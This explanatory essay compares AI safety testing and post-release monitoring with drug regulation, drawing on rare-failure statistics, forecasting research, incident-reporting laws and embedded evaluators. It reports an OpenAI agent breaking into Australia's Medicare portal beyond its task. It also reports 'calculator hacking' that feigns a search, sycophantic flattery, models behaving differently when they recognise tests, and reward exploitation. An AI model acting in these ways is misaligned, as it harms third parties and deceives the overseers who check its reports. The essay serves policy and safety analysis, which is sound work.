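OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing stage for users who want to give direct feedback. Like the changes to drug testing after the four withdrawals, the new tests target a harm that has already been seen. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. This could help catch harms nobody has named, but acting on vague unease will also delay some harmless updates.

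### Failures too rare for 10,000 conversations

Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Samaa TV reported in August 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT more than three billion messages a day. If a conversation contains ten messages on average, that is 300 million conversations, and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean

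$$300{,}000{,}000\times\frac{3}{10{,}000}=90{,}000$$

bad conversations a day. The figure would probably be higher now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and has more than 1 billion today, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. To bring the upper limit down to one bad conversation a day, the developer would need 900 million clean test conversations, as many as users have in three days.

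The same formula gives the chance of missing a rare harm in a drug trial and in a chatbot test. Hy's law predicted that troglitazone would cause liver failure in one of every 12,500 patients. If a chatbot failed once in 12,500 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 45% chance of missing the failure. After release, at about 300 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about 24,000 times a day. A bad answer is usually much less serious than liver failure, though, and a user can ignore it.

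These totals also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The measured gap between models depended on the definition.

### Forecasting from near misses

The troglitazone trials recorded no cases of liver failure, but two of its more common precursor. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for similar precursors in language models. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

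A language model's answers vary, so the same prompt (the text a user enters) can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. A single test would almost certainly show only a refusal. The researchers instead estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance is a near miss. As the number of prompts grows, the highest of these probabilities rise in a fairly regular way.

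In the following example, the figures are invented. A developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has at least a 1-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts has cut the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

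| Worst prompt in | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If $p_n$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the general rule is

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

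where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers estimate from the test. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line to them on a scale where this rule is linear. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

The team tested the forecasts on a stand-in for deployment. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers.

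The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

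In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecasts were right in three-quarters of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

A danger can also be spread across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, no single prompt looks alarming, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when every individual probability was low.

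Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 300 million conversations a day would be a factor of 300,000. They also assumed that prompts after release would resemble those in the test. That assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, where the team did most of its testing, because people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it fails.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real chatbot users' messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that some kinds of prompt are both rare and unusually dangerous. If the test contains none of them, the fitted line describes only the other prompts. Patients taking cerivastatin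 with gemfibrozil were likewise a rare group at unusually high risk. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but a test can miss rare, dangerous prompts whether the failure is mild or severe.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, and training also helped on the toxic messages. Training would not help if users found a kind of prompt that was also missing from the training data.

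### Newer ways to measure rare failures

Asking a model the same question 10,000 times to estimate a small probability takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead altered a model so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each such answer from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a case. The researchers needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as they would have needed from the original model.

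They also showed that testing each question only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was asked 10,000 times. An automated judge classified the answers. If it wrongly flagged even one in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would get a result almost that high. Such errors are probably not the main explanation, because the same judge flagged answers to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

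Angell's team found that an innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who measures that probability precisely for one wording may therefore know little about it for the wording the next user chooses.

OpenAI has tried basing pre-release tests on what users write. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

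When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The usual tests consist of difficult prompts that had previously caused trouble, so they measure how a model handles hard cases but not how often those cases occur.

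For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Many of the rates had barely changed, which makes that assumption hard to beat. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

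A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and the simulated conversations did contain far fewer clues that they were tests than ordinary tests do. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

Simulated conversations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but at 300 million conversations a day it would occur about 30 times daily. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem, and instead searches for prompts that produce severe behaviour, then estimates how likely such prompts are. It applies this method to 12 models, looking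 for answers that consume excessive computing resources.

### Distress among chatbot users

A chatbot that pushed a small number of people into a mental health crisis would be hard to identify, because people have always had such crises. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed possible signs of one. Applying its percentages to a billion weekly users gives large numbers:

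| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,500,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,500,000 |

The groups overlap, and the message figure for suicide also counts vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts.

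OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially. It has to accept some false alarms to catch most real cases. Suppose that 200 in every million users are in crisis, and the software detects 160 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, that adds 500 people. The software would flag 0.066% of users, close to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but only about a quarter of the people flagged would be in crisis. The true share could also be higher than the estimate, because some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

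Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show that ChatGPT caused any of those crises. Some people may become ill because a chatbot encouraged their delusions, while others may already be ill and turn to it because it's available at any hour. A product that reaches a billion people will have many users in crisis even if it has no effect on them, just as many mothers of babies with birth defects had taken Bendectin. ChatGPT may also prevent some crises by sending people to a helpline.

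The missing figure is the rate of such crises among similar people who do not use chatbots. OpenAI's method cannot measure this rate because it looks for signs of distress in messages, and non-users send none. Researchers would need a measure available for both groups, such as hospital admissions. They would also have to account for why people use chatbots. If lonely people use them more, heavy users will be worse off on average even if the chatbot does them some good. Researchers who compare drugs face the same kind of bias, which they call confounding by indication.

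Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not would remove the bias, but the trial would have to be enormous. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people would have a first episode of psychosis each year without using a chatbot. By the same calculation as for rofecoxib, detecting a doubling would take about 78,000 person-years in each group, and detecting a 10% increase would take about 5.5 million. Yet among a billion users, a 10% increase would mean 30,000 extra cases a year.

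Developers can more easily compare two versions of a model. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a one-week A/B test with about 2.4 million users on each version could detect a 10% relative increase. The two groups together would make up less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users. The test would show which version was worse but not whether both were harmful, and it would count signs of distress in conversations instead of diagnosed illness.

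OpenAI reported that its October update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across these areas. Clinicians who rated difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Both results measure what the model writes, which is another surrogate endpoint. Better responses probably help people in crisis, but neither result shows that fewer users became ill or hurt themselves.

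The chatbot case therefore resembles rofecoxib mainly in how hard it is to prove harm. Placebo-controlled trials eventually showed that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but OpenAI's percentages are compatible with a chatbot that harms many people, harms very few, or helps more than it harms.

### Long conversations and changing use

A longer conversation with a chatbot is the closest equivalent to a higher dose of cerivastatin. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

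Long conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose that each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A conversation with 100 replies then has a 9.5% chance of including at least one:

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

If the risk doubles halfway through because the safeguards have weakened, the chance rises to about 14%. A test with one question and one answer would measure only the original 0.1%. People in serious distress may also be more likely to talk to a chatbot for hours, so the longest conversations may include many of the people most at risk.

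OpenAI gave no figure for how quickly the safeguards weaken, so outsiders cannot calculate how the risk rises with conversation length. By October it had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them. The failure rate in ordinary use should therefore be well below 5%. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes meant to help the model detect danger that emerges gradually.

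Simulated deployment covers only part of this problem. Williams and colleagues start from real conversations, including long ones, but generate only the next reply. If a new model would gradually influence a user in ways the old model would not, the simulation cannot show it, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though a problem confined to a few very long conversations might not have affected their averages.

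Use also changes after people sign up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months people send 50% more messages a day than when they joined, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. A test that accurately represents new users will therefore become less representative as those users gain experience. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI noted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

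That update also had something like a drug interaction. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users. It also found cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

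This comparison is fairly close. Longer conversations and combined features can create risks that short, separate tests miss, as higher doses of cerivastatin and its combination with gemfibrozil did. Both kinds of risk are easy to investigate once someone thinks of them, and a developer can run thousands of long test conversations without putting any user at risk. But a pharmacologist can list the main enzymes that remove a drug from the body and test each one, while developers have no comparable list of the ways people will use a chatbot.

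## Where AI differs from a drug, and what monitoring after release requires

Developers cannot list in advance every way people will use a chatbot, but when the model runs on their own servers, they can record every request and every answer. A drug company ships pills and may never learn who took them.

### Counting every use

Suppose users report 40 dangerous answers about medicines in one month. The developer can count the questions people asked about medicines that month, say 80 million, and calculate a reported rate of 1 in 2 million. It can also search the other answers for dangerous ones that nobody reported. A drug's maker can't do either of these things with spontaneous reports.

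A chatbot's logs contain what the model wrote, but usually not what the reader did next. If someone takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, the conversation is in the developer's records and the injury is in the hospital's, and nobody connects them. Drug researchers can more easily link a drug to a later injury, because a health insurer's files include both the prescription and the hospital bill.

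AI developers can also run large randomised comparisons easily. If a developer with a billion weekly users gives 1% of them one version of a model and another 1% a second version, each group accumulates about 192,000 person-years of use in a week. That is 40 times what a trial would have needed to detect a doubling of heart attacks on rofecoxib. But a week is too short to reveal harms that take months to develop, as troglitazone's liver injury often did. To find those, a developer would have to keep people on the same version for months.

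A developer can also withdraw a hosted model within hours. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Merrell finished recalling its thalidomide samples almost eight months after the German withdrawal. But switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves, such as sending payments or deleting files.

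### Models that change and copies that remain

Developers replace their models often, so evidence about them goes out of date. Among the drugs that Downing's team followed, the first safety problem came a median of 4.2 years after approval. If a developer replaced its model every three months, the sixteenth replacement would be in use by then. Some evidence carries over from one model to the next. When OpenAI's researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, the previous model's rates were about as accurate a forecast as their simulation, but those rates cannot predict a fault that the previous model did not have.

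Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then has no logs of how people use those copies and no way to recall them. Stocks of a withdrawn drug run out or expire, but people can copy the weights indefinitely and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights would reveal many ordinary faults, but not what people do once the safeguards are gone.

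Tests of AI have another weakness that drug trials lack. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites earlier work in which Apollo and OpenAI demonstrated this. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than a clean drug trial of the same size.

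### How shared faults undermine the rule of three

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. This is roughly true of liver failure, because one patient's injury does not make another's more likely. Copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever makes one copy fail may make all of them fail.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an agent for ten days and sees no serious failure. That is 100,000 agent-days, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. Now suppose that a certain kind of outside event, such as a change to a widely used payment website, makes every copy fail on the day it happens, and that the chance of one is 1% each day. The chance that the test includes no such day is

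$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$$

The test would probably find no failures, even though the true average is one failure per 100 agent-days, more than 300 times the supposed limit. The developer has effectively made ten observations, one per day, rather than 100,000 separate trials, so the rule gives a limit of about 30%.

Real failures usually lie between complete independence and complete dependence. Statisticians who survey whole villages or households have a formula for this. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and any two in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

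$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. In the example, each day is a group of 10,000:

| Correlation between copies on the same day | Equivalent independent observations | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | About 9,100 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | About 990 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30% |

The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures, but it shows that even a small correlation can greatly weaken the result. At a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100 times higher than the simple rule gives. Adding copies barely helps, because even an unlimited number of them over ten days would provide no more information than 1,000 independent observations. The developer would learn more by testing on more days, with more kinds of task and more websites.

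Correlated failures also remove the early warning that staged release depends on. If a million agents each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any given day, independently of one another, about 10,000 would fail every day, and the developer would notice on the first. If a shared fault made them all fail together at the same rate, there would be no failures for about 100 days on average, and then a million at once. RotaShield's harm appeared case by case, so the CDC could suspend the vaccine after 15 reports.

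But shared faults are easier to repair. Once engineers reproduce a failure in one copy, they can rerun it as often as they like and then correct every hosted copy.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee that AI systems should undergo a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the case at greater length in *Safe before sale*. It proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to prove at several stages that the models are safe, and that regulators should keep monitoring the models after release.

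Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. Applied simply, they argue, it would suit frontier AI poorly for four reasons:

- The product is hard to define. A regulator might approve a model and then see the developer add memory or web search.
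- Nobody knows enough about some possible harms to put probabilities on them, so a regulator could not easily decide what a trial should measure.
- Harm can spread. Most drugs injure the person who takes them, but an agent can injure people who have never used it.
- Several companies may share responsibility, for instance when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of these obstacles.

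The first obstacle has grown since then, because developers increasingly sell agents. In October 2026, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, pointed out that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss this effect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A regulator who licensed only the model would miss it too.

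Approval before sale could also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks, such as a model trying to corrupt the training of its successor, arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. This is a good objection to reviewing only the finished product. But the FDA's authority begins before the first human trial, so a regulator modelled closely on it would review internal use as well.

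The best argument for requiring approval is that developers would have to prove their models safe, as Merrell had to do with thalidomide, instead of setting their own standard, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The strongest objection is delay. The FDA's fast-track review of troglitazone took about six months, long enough for a developer that releases a model every three months to produce two more. If those newer models were safer, users would have to keep using a less safe one during the review.

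Later proposals have mostly borrowed other parts of drug regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group the state's governor convened, recommended disclosure, outside assessment and a system for reporting adverse events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked to banking instead, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

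### Checking the reasoning instead of the result

Trials and incident reports both judge a system by what happens after people use it. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (Ought, 2022), argues for a different approach. In a process-based system, people can understand how the task is broken into steps and they supervise the reasoning in each one, whereas developers train an outcome-based system as a whole on its final results.

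One of their examples is an AI adviser for a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor has examined thoroughly with AI tools and judged good before seeing the results. A mixed version would imitate decisions that people chose in advance, but use an opaque forecasting model to pick among several that look equally good.

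Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, some tasks have no outcome to learn from when people need the answer. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, and the same problem affects policy decisions and much theoretical research. Second, training on outcomes encourages a system to exploit flaws in the measure. If a developer rewards the truck-scheduling program for fast deliveries, the program will earn rewards for leaving out rest breaks. Someone who reviewed the design step by step could reject that choice before a truck left the depot.

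According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each step according to the supervisor's opinion of it and ignores the later results, but the supervisor can think as far ahead as they like. The system therefore gains nothing from a plan whose benefits the supervisor cannot see.

The clearest early evidence came from mathematics. OpenAI trained one model to grade solutions using feedback on every step, and another using feedback on the final answer alone. When each picked the best of many attempted solutions, the first chose a correct one for 78% of problems and the second for 72%, according to OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). OpenAI cautioned in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond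 mathematics. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a step is either valid or invalid regardless of what happens afterwards.

Process supervision becomes less reliable as the reasoning gets longer. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a serious flaw in one of every 500 steps. In a chain of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one overlooked flaw is

$$1-0.998^{1000}\approx 86\%$$

For a program of 40,000 lines, the reviewer would need other AI tools to do much of the checking, and would then have to decide whether to trust them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. As part of its current work at OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine oversight would be detectable, so the companies do not treat this as settled.

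Even reasoning that people can follow may lead to harm nobody foresees. Pharmacologists had plausible reasons to expect both harm and benefit from rofecoxib, and needed trials to learn which effect was larger. People who supervise the reasoning can rule out some bad plans and decide what to watch for, but they still need reports of what happens after release.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

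American drug companies have 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious reaction that the label does not mention. Lawmakers have now set similar deadlines for AI:

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency-services office; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
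| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |

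A voluntary EU code of practice sets more precise deadlines for general-purpose models. Developers that sign it have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

These laws cover far fewer events than drug reporting does. SB 53 applies mainly to incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly harmful advice, that would probably not qualify. California also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so outside researchers cannot search the reports for patterns as they search the FDA's database.

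### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password.

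| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
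| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 92 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June. The 17 June date given elsewhere is probably in California time, since the agent got in before dawn in Australia.

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the direct harm was probably small. But the vulnerability stayed open for nearly three months, and someone else could have used it.

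For up to two-thirds of the delay before its email, OpenAI had not noticed the breach. It discovered the breach only during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Logs can be useful because they make such a review possible, whereas no drug company could search back through every dose anyone had taken. But they were no use for protecting anyone until OpenAI searched them. The agency had not noticed the intrusion either, so it could not have filed its own report.

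OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell the Australian government. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Calling the agency's head of security might have saved a day or more. The government then took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the prime minister's office and its own AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI's disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

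A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have produced a report two weeks sooner, and a 72-hour deadline nearly four weeks sooner. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The American laws might not have applied, since the breach caused no known injury. They also direct reports to state officials and not to the victim, so even an on-time report to California might not have reached Canberra. A reporting deadline would have been more useful here if OpenAI had also been required to search its agents' logs regularly and warn anyone the agents had affected.

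The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders could not have found the Medicare breach by testing OpenAI's public models. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both let outside evaluators work on their premises, where they can examine unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR people work there, with company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

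A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's.

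The groups differ in what they may publish:

| Evaluator | What it may publish | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports, including the limits of its work | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
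| Transluce at OpenAI | A report over which it has editorial control | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Some findings as the work progresses | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further restriction on Apollo. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

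METR soon had to work under restrictions itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers now have to take much of the assessment on trust. They are still better informed than doctors were about cerivastatin, because METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, whereas nobody outside Bayer knew there was a trial to ask for.

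Critics object to both arrangements. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Researchers quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the company has fallen well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

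Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Governments could give evaluators authority that a company cannot revoke, and Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments might support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

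The rule on internal models may matter most for incidents like the Medicare breach. If Transluce found that an agent used only inside OpenAI had broken into a government website, the pilot's terms would let it tell the board committee that receives its unredacted findings, but not the public.
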